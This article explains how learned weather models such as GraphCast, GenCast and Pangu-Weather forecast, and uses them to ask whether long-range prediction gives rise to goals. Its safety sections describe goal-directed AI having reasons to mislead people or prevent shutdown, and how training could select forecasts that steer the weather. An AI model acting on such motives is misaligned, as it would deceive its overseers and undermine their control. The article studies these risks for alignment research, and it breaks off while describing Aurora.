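# Machine-learned weather models as long-range predictors without goals

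## How learned weather models forecast, and the question of goals

A learned weather model is a neural network, trained on records of past weather, that predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. Its operators feed each prediction back in as the next input to extend the forecast to ten days or more. Five models released from 2022 onwards made the method known: FourCastNet from the chip maker Nvidia, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind, and Aurora from Microsoft Research. Weather services now run such models every day, alongside older programs that calculate the weather from the laws of physics. The models are also relevant outside meteorology, to the question of whether a machine can learn to model the distant future without coming to have goals about it.

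### The atmosphere as numbers

Forecasters lay a grid over the globe and give each grid point values for temperature, wind, humidity and so on, at the ground and at a series of heights above it. A state is the full set of values for one moment. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) used a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, about 28 kilometres at the equator, which makes 721 × 1,440 = 1,038,240 points. Each point has five surface quantities, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, and six more at each of 37 pressure levels (meteorologists mark height by air pressure, which falls with altitude). That comes to 5 + 6 × 37 = 227 numbers per point, and 235,680,480 for the whole state.

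No set of instruments measures all of that. Satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft sample the air unevenly, and forecasters fill the gaps with a physics model. In numerical weather prediction, a computer starts from one state of the atmosphere, solves the governing equations to find the state a little later, and repeats the process from there. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, runs one of the best such models, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the centre combines the latest observations with a short-range forecast to produce an "analysis", an estimate of the present state from which the next forecast starts.

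A reanalysis applies the same procedure to the past, using one fixed version of the physics model so that decades of weather data share a consistent format. Most learned weather models train on ECMWF's ERA5, which reaches back to 1940. According to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), the centre has begun work on a successor and expects to publish the first parts towards the end of 2027.

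So the networks learn mostly from a physics model's reconstruction of the weather, and only indirectly from thermometers and satellites. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that the forecasts inherit the reconstruction's biases, including those in rain and in temperature near the ground.

### From six hours to ten days

GraphCast takes two states as input, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Strictly, the network computes a change, which the program adds to the current state. If x(t) stands for the state at step t and f for the network, then

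x(t+1) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t−1)).

Suppose a forecast starts at noon on a Monday. The first step takes the analyses for 6 a.m. and noon and predicts the state at 6 p.m. The second step takes the noon analysis and that prediction, and predicts the state at midnight. From the third step on, both inputs are GraphCast's own predictions, and the model receives no new observations. Forty steps of six hours cover ten days. A long forecast made this way is called a rollout. A prediction's lead time is the time between the start of the forecast and the moment the prediction describes, so step 20 has a lead time of five days.

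GraphCast uses the same 36.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) for every step of a ten-day forecast. It runs the network forty times, which takes under a minute on one of Google's AI chips. ECMWF's physics model needs about an hour on a supercomputer, though at a finer resolution.

Errors in each step's forecast become part of the next step's input, and small errors grow because the atmosphere is chaotic. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), most of the information in the starting state is gone after about two weeks.

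Training determines the function f. Lam and colleagues had the network make predictions from pairs of states in 39 years of ERA5 data, from 1979 to 2017. They computed the differences between each prediction and the ERA5 state for that moment, squared them, and averaged the squares with a weight for each height. This weighted average is the loss, the number that training minimizes. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusted every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, for about four weeks on 32 chips. The loss covered a single six-hour step at first, and later short rollouts of up to 12 steps, or three days.

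The choice of loss shapes the forecasts. Squared error penalizes a large miss much more than a small one, so if a storm could go either north or south, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is a weak smear across both tracks. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast's maps grow blurrier at longer lead times. Many newer models avoid this problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts from the same starting moment whose spread represents the uncertainty. They are commonly trained with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is low when the forecasts lie close to what happened and their spread matches the actual uncertainty.

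Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on weather from 2018, which was not in its training data. They compared its forecasts with those of HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them.

### Where the models stand in late 2026

By the start of 2026 ECMWF was running four outside models twice a day as an experiment: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora and FourCastNet. It stopped running them in May, for reasons given in *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026). The centre was about to upgrade the IFS, whose analysis gave every outside model its starting state. The team therefore ran the models for two months on analyses from the new version and compared the errors with those from the old one.

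The upgrade improved the physics forecasts, hardly changed those of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, and made those of GraphCast and Aurora worse. GraphCast, for example, forecast colder temperatures over north-eastern Europe and Russia, perhaps because the new IFS version represents sea ice differently. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to fine-tuning, a last round of training on a smaller set of more specific data. Fine-tuning had made GraphCast and Aurora more accurate, but also more sensitive to the exact kind of analysis they start from. There were also more ordinary reasons to stop, since Pangu-Weather and Aurora gave no rain forecast and the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had moved on to ensemble models.

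ECMWF now runs its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to ECMWF's documentation, the single-forecast version became operational on 25 February 2025 and the ensemble version on 1 July 2025. ECMWF runs the ensemble's 51 forecasts alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) (ECMWF, 2025). Both versions moved to AIFS v2 on 12 May 2026, the same day the upgraded IFS became operational.

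The old AIFS had the same weakness as GraphCast. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that its near-ground temperature errors rose by up to 20% when it started from the new analysis. Fine-tuning on samples of that analysis removed nearly all of the added error. Version 2 also forecasts snow cover and ocean waves, with wave-height errors about 10% below those of the physics model. It still starts each forecast from the IFS analysis.

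The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) built its Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) on GraphCast, which it trained further on American analyses. NOAA's *Change Log* dates the first version to December 2025. According to figures in ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, a 16-day forecast takes 0.3% of the computing that the agency's physics model needs.

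NOAA does not intend to retire the physics model. In CBS News' *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*, Daryl Kleist, deputy director of the agency's modelling centre, attributes much of the new models' skill to their training on analysis data, which came largely from the older models.

The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) describes an upgrade made on 27 July 2026. The upgrade replaced the point-by-point squared error with a loss that compares weather patterns across the globe by their size, and it included fine-tuning on rollouts. The document reports less blurring at long lead times and better forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity.

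Google released its current model, WeatherNext 3, on 3 September 2026 and lists it as a successor to GraphCast and GenCast. It makes an ensemble of 64 forecasts that reach 15 days ahead in six-hour steps, though it fills in many variables hour by hour. Rasp and colleagues added live satellite images to its inputs and weather-station readings to the values it learns to predict, neither of which GraphCast had. The satellite images let it start a new forecast every hour, although the hourly runs between the main ones stop at 48 hours. According to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), its forecasts feed Search, Maps and the Gemini app.

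ECMWF's experimental AIFS-SUBS model forecasts six weeks ahead in about 40 steps of 24 hours. The centre announced its real-time runs on 4 December 2026. A separate ECMWF prototype trains only on observations and builds its starting state from the last 30 hours of them, without using any analysis or reanalysis.

### Two readings

These systems represent the future in considerable detail. A GraphCast forecast can contain a tropical cyclone several days before it reaches land, and an ordinary tracking program can extract the storm's path from the predicted winds and pressures. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its cyclone model is now as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were at two. Nothing suggests that any of these networks tries to bring the cyclone ashore or keep it at sea. They do not appear to have a goal, meaning an outcome that a system selects its outputs to achieve.

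The IFS, a physics model, also represents next week's weather, and no one suspects it of having goals. People wrote its equations and code, and can say what each part is for. GraphCast's inner workings were instead produced by training, which kept whatever lowered the loss, and a low loss alone does not show what kind of process achieves it. The dispute over goals is therefore about learned models.

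On one reading, the weather models are proof that long-range modelling needs no goals. They predict very well but have no goals, which shows that a network can learn how the world develops over many steps without acquiring any preference among the ways it might develop.

On the other reading, weather models lack goals because their training conditions are so narrow. The data describe air and water, and the loss measures only forecast error. If so, we could infer little from these models about a network trained on other data or with a different kind of loss.

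The disagreement matters because some AI safety researchers propose to build powerful AI that predicts and does not act. People would ask such a system what would happen if a government raised a tax or a hospital changed a treatment, then decide for themselves what to do. These researchers think much of the danger from advanced AI comes from systems that pursue outcomes, because such systems have a reason to mislead people who might interfere or to stop people from switching them off. A system that only predicts would have no such reason, but the plan works only if the system does not start pursuing outcomes as it becomes more capable.

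If the first reading is right, the weather models are small working examples of the plan, and developers could extend them to other subjects and longer horizons without expecting goals to appear. If the second is right, the plan removes the conditions that made the weather models safe. Questions about taxes and treatments require data produced by people, who have goals and react to forecasts. A forecast of a bank run can help to start one, whereas a forecast of a cyclone's track does not change its path. Developers would then have to check for goals again each time they changed the data, the loss or the horizon, even if the models had a good record in meteorology.

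## What would count as a goal in a forecasting model

Both readings assume that the weather models have no goals, and testing this requires a more precise definition of a goal. A system that selects its outputs to achieve an outcome would select different outputs if those led to the outcome instead. For example, someone on a bus to the station has the goal of getting there if they would take the tram on a day when the bus goes elsewhere.

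Three checks follow for a forecasting model:

1. By behaviour: if the consequences of the system's outputs changed, would its outputs change too?
2. By mechanism: does the system represent an outcome internally, and select its outputs through that representation?
3. By training: did the loss ever give credit for influencing the thing predicted?

The training check concerns where a goal could have come from, so it is indirect evidence and can disagree with the other two checks. *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a network that learns the video game Pong by reinforcement learning (training that makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward). Such a network may have no model of what happens when the paddle moves, and may only repeat moves that won before. It would then fail the mechanism check, even though its training rewarded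 it for influencing the game. A chess program that searches ahead passes the mechanism check because it picks moves by the positions they lead to, even if people wrote every line of it and it was never trained.

### Changing what the outputs lead to

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn the behavioural check into a formal definition. They propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy, the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes, if its actions had different effects. They contrast this with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would not have grown to fit a wider one.

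Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but because of ice it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the right with probability 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left once it has learned of the change over repeated trials.

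To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues give each variable in a causal model a partner, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's move is its decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and watches which others respond. A variable D counts as a decision, and U as the utility it serves, if two conditions hold:

- The rule for D responds to a change in the mechanism of U, even after the experimenter has cut U off from everything that U affects.
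- The rule for D stops responding once the experimenter has cut D off from everything that D affects.

The first condition separates ends from means. The mouse's position is only a means, because the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The second condition requires the system to respond because of the effects of its own output.

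A thermostat passes a loose version of this check. If someone opens a window, the heater warms the room less, and the thermostat leaves it on for longer. But Kenton and colleagues point out that if someone swapped the heater for a cooler, the thermostat would not adapt. It would turn the cooler on in a cold room and leave it on. Engineers who knew about the swap would have designed a different thermostat, so on this definition the agent is the thermostat together with its design process, not the thermostat alone.

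GraphCast with fixed weights fails even the loose version. A thermostat measures the result of its own output, whereas GraphCast receives either its own predictions or an analysis of the real atmosphere, which its earlier forecasts did not change. GraphCast also fails the strict version, but that is weak evidence, because Kenton and colleagues say the same of most networks produced by reinforcement learning, whose policies stop adapting when training ends. Humans pass because someone can tell them what has changed. GraphCast cannot be told what people do with its forecasts, because its input is only two states of the atmosphere.

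The result is different if the training process counts as part of the system. Training would have produced a different network if the developers had scored errors differently, and it would have had nothing to respond to if the forecast had not affected the loss. So GraphCast and its training together strictly meet the definition of an agent, with low error as the utility. This would be a concern if the system could lower its error by changing the weather, since calm, regular weather is easier to forecast. Whether it could depends on what the forecast can affect during training.

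### What training on an archive gives credit for

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a tool for the training check. They draw a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what, with the decision and the utility marked. A system has an instrumental control incentive on some variable X when steering X is a way of getting utility. Formally, let d be an alternative decision, and let U(X_d) be the utility that would result if X took the value that d would give it while d changed nothing else directly. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in a given situation if, for every optimal policy,

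E[U(X_d) | situation] ≠ E[U | situation].

In practice one seldom needs to compute this. Everitt and colleagues prove that some choice of numbers produces such an incentive exactly when the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. The diagram cannot show how strong the incentive is.

Their example of a dangerous chain is a system that recommends posts and receives utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. If emotional users click more predictably, the system has an incentive to make users emotional. They also consider a university that predicts applicants' grades and scores the predictions for accuracy, where the predictions have no effect on the grades.

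Training on an archive looks like the university's case. Let S₀ be the starting state, F₁ the forecast for six hours later, S₁ the state that ERA5 records for that moment, and L the loss:

```
S₀ → F₁ → L
S₀ → S₁ → L
```

The loss compares F₁ with S₁. No arrow runs from F₁ to S₁, because the weather in the training data had already happened when GraphCast was built. For example, S₁ might be the weather at 6 p.m. on a day in 1987, decades before GraphCast existed. There is therefore no control incentive on S₁. Training can lower the loss only by changing the forecast, so it never rewards the model for causing weather.

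ERA5, like other reanalyses, blends observations with a short-range forecast, but that forecast comes from ECMWF's physics model, so there is still no arrow from F₁. If a weather service used a learned model for the short-range forecast instead, that model's outputs would affect the analyses its successors train on.

In a rollout the first forecast does have a consequence:

```
S₀ → F₁ → F₂
S₀ → S₁ → S₂
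F₁ → L₁ ← S₁
F₂ → L₂ ← S₂
```

GraphCast computes F₂ partly from F₁. In one-step training this makes no difference, because each short forecast starts from a recorded state and is scored only on its own error. In multi-step training, which GraphCast went through in its later stages, the developers score L₁ and L₂ together and trace the error back through both steps. This completes the chain F₁ → F₂ → L₂, so the diagram allows a control incentive on F₂. (The theorem covers a single decision, so one has to treat the second step as a fixed rule and consider only the first.) Training can then reward a first step for its effect on the second, perhaps making the six-hour forecast less accurate. But the first step affects the model's own next forecast, and the diagram still has no arrow from any forecast to S₁ or S₂.

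Everitt and colleagues proposed to repair the recommender by rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, so that it would gain nothing by changing the real user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues object that the diagram of this design fits two different systems. If the developers fit the user model to past click data, that data already reflects how posts change people, and the recommender will adapt to this effect. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict the clicks of the original, uninfluenced user, but their diagram does not show whether it does. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can rely on the diagram only if none of the mechanisms other than the decision rule respond to one another. Training on a weather archive seems to meet that condition, because people wrote the loss formula and the physics of the atmosphere does not depend on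 it.

Cloud seeding is a harder case because it lets the forecast affect the weather. Suppose an agency sprays clouds with rain-making particles whenever a model gives at least a 30% chance of rain, and that from a certain starting state the true chance is 40% without spraying and 90% with it. A model with fixed weights, trained before the programme began, continues to forecast 40%. Its forecast now brings rain, but it would forecast the same if the agency sprayed to prevent rain, so it influences the weather without aiming at anything. Retraining on the records of those days makes the model accurate again, with a forecast of 90%. This training still doesn't reward it for causing rain, because its new forecasts can't change the weather already recorded. The danger comes if the developers try several versions of the model in live forecasting and keep the one with the lowest error. A forecast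 of 90% has an average squared error of 0.09, while any forecast low enough to stop the spraying leaves the chance of rain at 40% and has an average squared error above 0.25. The developers would then be selecting for forecasts that make the weather predictable, even if they did not intend to.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), takes a candidate utility function U. For each level of success at U, it constructs the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is the amount by which the best-fitting of these policies predicts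 the system better than a random guess would:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π_maxent(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, the maximum is over the constructed policies π_maxent, the sum is over the system's decisions D, and n is the number of options at each decision.

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gets log ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident.

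A thermostat should score high on MEG with respect to room temperature. The hypothesis that it is trying to hold 20 degrees predicts its switching well, and in ordinary use nobody tests it by replacing the heater with a cooler. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes a system only under the conditions in which someone has observed it. They suggest that running MEG on deliberately altered conditions, of the kind Kenton and colleagues use, might fix this. They also criticize Kenton and colleagues' approach because nobody has defined what makes a variable a "mechanism". One can draw a causal diagram of the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the diagram that includes them.

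The most relevant result for weather models is MacDermott and colleagues' proof that a system always scores zero towards anything it cannot affect. In the diagram of archive training, GraphCast cannot affect the actual weather, so its score towards the actual weather is zero, and no experiment is needed to show this.

A score of zero for goal-directedness does not show that a forecasting model has no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good, so the mouse scores zero whichever one it takes. No behaviour could score higher in that maze, so the zero cannot show that the mouse does not want cheese. Likewise, as long as forecasts do not move cyclones, a forecaster that would push a cyclone ashore if it could scores zero, and so does one with no such tendency. The score results from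 how people connected the model to the world, so it is not evidence about the network itself. MacDermott and colleagues concede that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness is not the same as a lack of goal-directedness.

The opposite error, attributing goals too freely, is just as easy to make. Any deterministic system can get the maximum score when measured against its own outputs, since some utility function always ranks exactly those outputs highest. By that standard, GraphCast has the goal of producing exactly the maps it produces. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding a system's own outputs from the possible targets. This restriction matters for a rollout because F₂ is a consequence of F₁ but also one of the model's outputs, so a high score towards F₂ might mean very little.

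Some critics think choices like these undermine attempts to measure goal-directedness. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency depends on an observer's prior commitments, such as where to draw the system's boundary and which goals to count as meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can pass for one whose goal is to do so. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that goal-directedness can be an objective measure. For instance, they doubt that one can distinguish the goal of eating cheese from the goal of eating it later or eating this particular piece.

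*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. That seems good enough for weather models. One can state the boundary (the network with fixed weights, or the network plus its training) and the candidate goals (states of the real atmosphere). Whether forecasts affect the weather they are scored against is then a factual question. Small differences between candidate goals also matter less when the system has no influence over any of them.

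### Looking for selection inside the network

The mechanism check is necessary because, as the cyclone example shows, two networks can behave alike but differ inside. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well one can predict an agent's behaviour in new settings from its past behaviour alone, even if a model of the world is assumed to guide it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds two practical problems. A system may have a goal but fail at the task because it lacks the skill. A system with a different goal may also behave exactly as its developers hope whenever doing so serves that goal.

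In Arbital's account of consequentialist reasoning, a system forecasts what its possible actions would lead to, ranks the outcomes, and takes the action whose outcome ranks highest. A weather model forecasts the atmosphere very well and outputs that forecast, but nobody designed it to predict what would follow from issuing one forecast rather than another, or to rank the results. The mechanism check is a search for signs that training produced these abilities anyway.

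Arghal and colleagues looked for evidence of goals in GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as it moved one step at a time through grid mazes towards a goal square. Its behaviour looked purposeful. Rotating or mirroring the maze made no significant difference to its performance, and it fetched a key when a locked door blocked the way. But it also picked up the key in 17% of runs where there was no door to open, so its behaviour alone left some doubt about what its goal was. The researchers then trained probes, small programs that estimate a given fact from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, and plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with what the probes found.

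To show that the model uses the map to choose its moves, and not just that the two are consistent, an experimenter would have to alter the map inside the network and see the moves change to match. Showing that a weather model has a goal would take even stronger evidence. Finding next week's cyclone inside GraphCast would show very little, since a network can hardly forecast a cyclone without representing it in some form. Evidence of a goal would be a network that generates several candidates for F₁, works out what each would lead to, and keeps the one with the best result. AI safety researchers call this kind of learned internal search an inner optimizer. Multi-step training gives some reason to look for one, because F₁ then affects a later score. Even so, the search would most likely rank candidates by how well F₂ matches the expected weather, which is a goal about forecasts and gives the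 model no reason to interfere with the atmosphere.

A goal about the atmosphere could arise even if the loss doesn't reward it. Arbital raises the concern that strong enough optimization of almost any kind may produce systems that plan. Natural selection has no foresight, but its strong selection for reproduction produced humans, who can plan. The analogy is weak for weather models, because planning helped our ancestors leave descendants, whereas a plan to change the weather cannot lower the error on an archive of past weather. A preference about real cyclones would have to arise by accident or as a by-product of something useful, and training would tend to remove it if it reduced accuracy. Such a preference is therefore unlikely, but the causal diagram alone cannot rule it out.

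## How the five models are built and trained

A causal diagram can treat a weather model as a single box that turns one state of the atmosphere into the next. The five models differ a good deal in how far ahead one step reaches and how information crosses the globe within it. They also differ in how many steps their developers scored together during training, which bears most directly on goals because only multi-step training can credit a forecast for its later effects.

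### FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather

Nvidia's FourCastNet came first, in February 2022. In *FourCastNet*, Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) describe a network that takes 20 variables describing the atmosphere at one time and predicts the same variables six hours later. It cuts the global map into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. With patches of 8 by 8 grid points, for example, the map has 90 × 180 = 16,200 patches.

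The weather in a patch six hours from now depends partly on what is happening elsewhere, so the network has to pass information between patches. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do this with attention: each patch computes how much to take from every other patch. For 16,200 patches that means about 262 million pairs. FourCastNet works with waves instead, and each of its layers does the following:

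1. A Fourier transform rewrites the map as a sum of waves, some as long as the whole map and some only a few patches long.
2. A small network adjusts the numbers attached to each wave and sets the weakest to zero.
3. The reverse transform turns the waves back into patches, and the layer adds the result to the patches it started with.

Each wave spans the whole map, so adjusting one changes all the patches at once. The amount of computation grows as N log N for N patches, compared with N² for attention. For 16,200 patches, N log N is roughly 230,000.

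Pathak and colleagues trained FourCastNet on 54,020 snapshots from ERA5, covering 1979 to 2015. They made 80 passes through the data with a loss on a single step, then 50 more with a loss that summed the errors of a two-step rollout. This second stage was already a short form of multi-step training. Training took about 16 hours in total on 64 graphics processors (GPUs).

A separate network estimates rain from the main network's output. Rain is zero in most places and occasionally very heavy, which makes it hard to predict along with the other variables. Pathak and colleagues also judged that it has little effect on the winds, pressures and temperatures that drive the forecast. The rain estimate never goes back into the rollout.

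FourCastNet produced a week's forecast in less than two seconds. Its errors were similar to those of ECMWF's physics model for about three days and then became larger. In *Pangu-Weather*, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022), who developed the model of that name at Huawei, compared the two models' errors in predicting the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard summary of the large-scale weather. Five days ahead, FourCastNet's typical error was about 49 metres, compared with 34 metres for the physics model. They attributed part of this gap to the 28 steps FourCastNet takes to make a seven-day forecast, because errors build up from one step to the next.

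Pangu-Weather reduces the number of steps in a forecast by using four networks, which predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. The program always takes the longest step that fits in the time remaining. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 56-hour forecast, which takes two 24-hour steps, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps. A seven-day forecast takes only seven steps.

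The drawback is that forecasts for neighbouring hours can come from quite different chains. The forecast for hour 24 is a single step from the starting state, while the one for hour 23 takes six steps (6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1) and uses none of the same networks. A storm could therefore jump unrealistically between the two maps. Bi and colleagues list this inconsistency among the system's limitations.

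Each of Pangu-Weather's four networks is a transformer with about 64 million parameters. Its input is a single weather state with 69 numbers per grid point: five variables at each of 13 pressure levels and four at the surface. Pangu-Weather keeps height as a third dimension and works with blocks of air, whereas FourCastNet treats its variables as layers of a flat map. To limit computation, each block exchanges information only with blocks in a small window around it, and the windows shift by half their width from one layer to the next so that information can spread further. The network also learns adjustments for latitude and height, since air behaves differently near the equator than near the poles.

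Bi and colleagues trained Pangu-Weather's four networks separately, each for about 16 days on 192 GPUs, using pairs of ERA5 states from 1979 to 2017. The loss was the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors, without squaring them. They computed it only on single forecasts, and the model chains forecasts into rollouts only when someone runs it after training.

In forecasts of 2018 weather, Pangu-Weather's errors were typically 10% lower than the physics model's and 30% lower than FourCastNet's. For 88 tropical cyclones from that year, its three-day forecasts of the storm's position were off by 120 kilometres on average, compared with 162 for ECMWF's high-resolution model. Bi and colleagues call the cyclone comparison somewhat unfair, because Pangu-Weather started from reanalysis and the physics model from the data available in real time.

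### One GraphCast step, from grid to mesh and back

GraphCast followed a few weeks after Pangu-Weather. It forecasts in six-hour steps. For a step starting at noon, the network receives 474 numbers for each grid point. Of these, 454 are the 227 weather values for noon and the 227 for 6 a.m. Another 15 give the incoming sunlight, the time of day and the time of year at the previous, current and next steps. The last five give the point's latitude and longitude, the height of the ground, and whether the point is on land or sea. The inputs do not include the year. Lam and colleagues also tried using one past state and three, and found that two worked better than one, while a third added too little to justify the memory it needed.

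The grid has 1,440 points in each row of latitude, so they crowd together towards the poles, and at each pole all 1,440 are the same place. This makes the grid awkward for calculation, so GraphCast moves the data to a mesh with nearly even spacing. To build the mesh, Lam and colleagues started with an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. They split each triangle into four, pushed the new corners out to the surface of a sphere, and did this six times. The final mesh has 40,962 nodes, roughly 110 kilometres apart. It also keeps the links from all the coarser versions, and the longest links span about 7,000 kilometres.

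The Lisbon point sends its data to the mesh nodes close to it. For each link, a small network computes a message from the numbers at both ends and the link's length and direction. Each mesh node adds up the messages it receives, and another small network uses the total to update the 512 numbers stored there.

The mesh nodes then exchange messages with one another in the same way for 16 rounds. If the mesh had only its finest links, information could travel about 1,800 kilometres in those 16 rounds. The long links allow conditions off the coast of North America to affect the node near Lisbon within a round or two. Each round has its own parameters, so different rounds can perform different computations. Lam and colleagues chose which nodes are linked and how many rounds there are, but nobody chose what the 512 numbers at each node should represent, so anyone looking for a possible goal has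 to examine those numbers.

Finally, the Lisbon point receives messages from the three mesh nodes at the corners of the triangle that contains it. Another small network turns these messages into 227 changes, one for each weather value, and the program adds them to the noon values to get the 6 p.m. forecast. The program does the same calculation for every grid point at once.

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast in 311,000 rounds of parameter adjustments. The first 300,000 used a single six-hour forecast, and the last 11,000, or 3.5%, used rollouts that grew from two steps to 12. Only in this last phase could training adjust the first forecast to improve later ones. The adjustments were also much smaller than before, so they refined a network that had already learned to forecast one step at a time.

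The weights in the loss also affected accuracy. Lam and colleagues weighted each height roughly by the density of the air, so the levels at or above 50 hectopascals, in the stratosphere, made up only 0.66% of the total weight. GraphCast did worst against ECMWF's physics model HRES in the stratosphere. When the two highest levels tested were excluded, GraphCast was significantly better than HRES on 99.7% of the remaining 1,180 comparisons. It also beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 comparisons that Bi and colleagues had published.

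### How GenCast draws a forecast out of noise

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather each give one forecast for a given starting state. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, gives a different forecast each time it runs, so running it many times produces an ensemble. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. GenCast takes two past states, each with 84 numbers per grid point, and predicts the state 12 hours later.

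Suppose that a cyclone is equally likely to turn north or south. GenCast makes one step of its forecast as follows:

1. The program fills the globe with random noise. This is the first candidate for the change in the weather over the next 12 hours.
2. The network receives the candidate, the two past states and a number for the amount of noise. It estimates what the change would look like with the noise removed. At this stage the estimate is vague, with a faint storm on both tracks.
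3. The program moves the candidate part of the way towards that estimate, which leaves a little less noise in it.
4. The network makes a new estimate. If the remaining noise happens to look slightly more like a storm in the north, the estimate leans north, and so does the next candidate.
5. After 20 such rounds no noise is left, and the candidate contains one sharp storm on the northern track. The program adds this change to the current state.

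Another run with different noise might end with a storm in the south. Each 12-hour step uses the network 39 times, because each of the 20 rounds except the last uses it twice. A 15-day forecast has 30 steps, so it uses the network 1,170 times, which takes about eight minutes on one of Google's AI chips.

The noise determines whether a GenCast forecast contains the northern storm or the southern one. The program refines a candidate forecast before outputting it, but it never compares the two storms or computes what either would lead to, so this is not the kind of internal selection that would be evidence of a goal. An ensemble of 50 forecasts contains both storms, roughly in proportion to the probability the model assigns each, and the program keeps all 50.

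To train GenCast, Price and colleagues took the real change between two ERA5 states 12 hours apart, added a random amount of noise and had the network estimate the original change. The loss was the squared error of that estimate. They trained the network only to predict the next state, 12 hours ahead, and never with its own predictions as input, although GenCast makes the longest forecasts of the five models.

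The step is 12 hours long because ERA5 combines observations in 12-hour blocks, and two states from the same block resemble each other more than two states from different blocks. With a six-hour step, the network would have had to learn changes both within and between blocks, whereas a 12-hour step always puts the target in the next block.

GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 comparisons for 2019. To measure how much of this came from the diffusion method, Price and colleagues trained a second version on the same data, with nearly the same network but without the noise. This version made one forecast per starting state, so they produced an ensemble by slightly altering the starting states. It matched or beat the physics-based ensemble on 82% of the comparisons, but GenCast beat this second version on 99%. The second version's forecasts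 were also overconfident, meaning they spread too little for the size of their errors.

### Aurora: general training first, then special subjects

Microsoft's Aurora is much larger than the others, with 1.3 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as GraphCast. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, designed it to learn first from many kinds of data and then adapt to new subjects with little further training. Like GraphCast, Aurora takes two past states as input. The first part of the network converts data with any set of variables, heights and grid spacing into a common internal form. The middle part, a transformer with 48 layers, moves this form forward six hours, and the last part converts the result back into weather maps.

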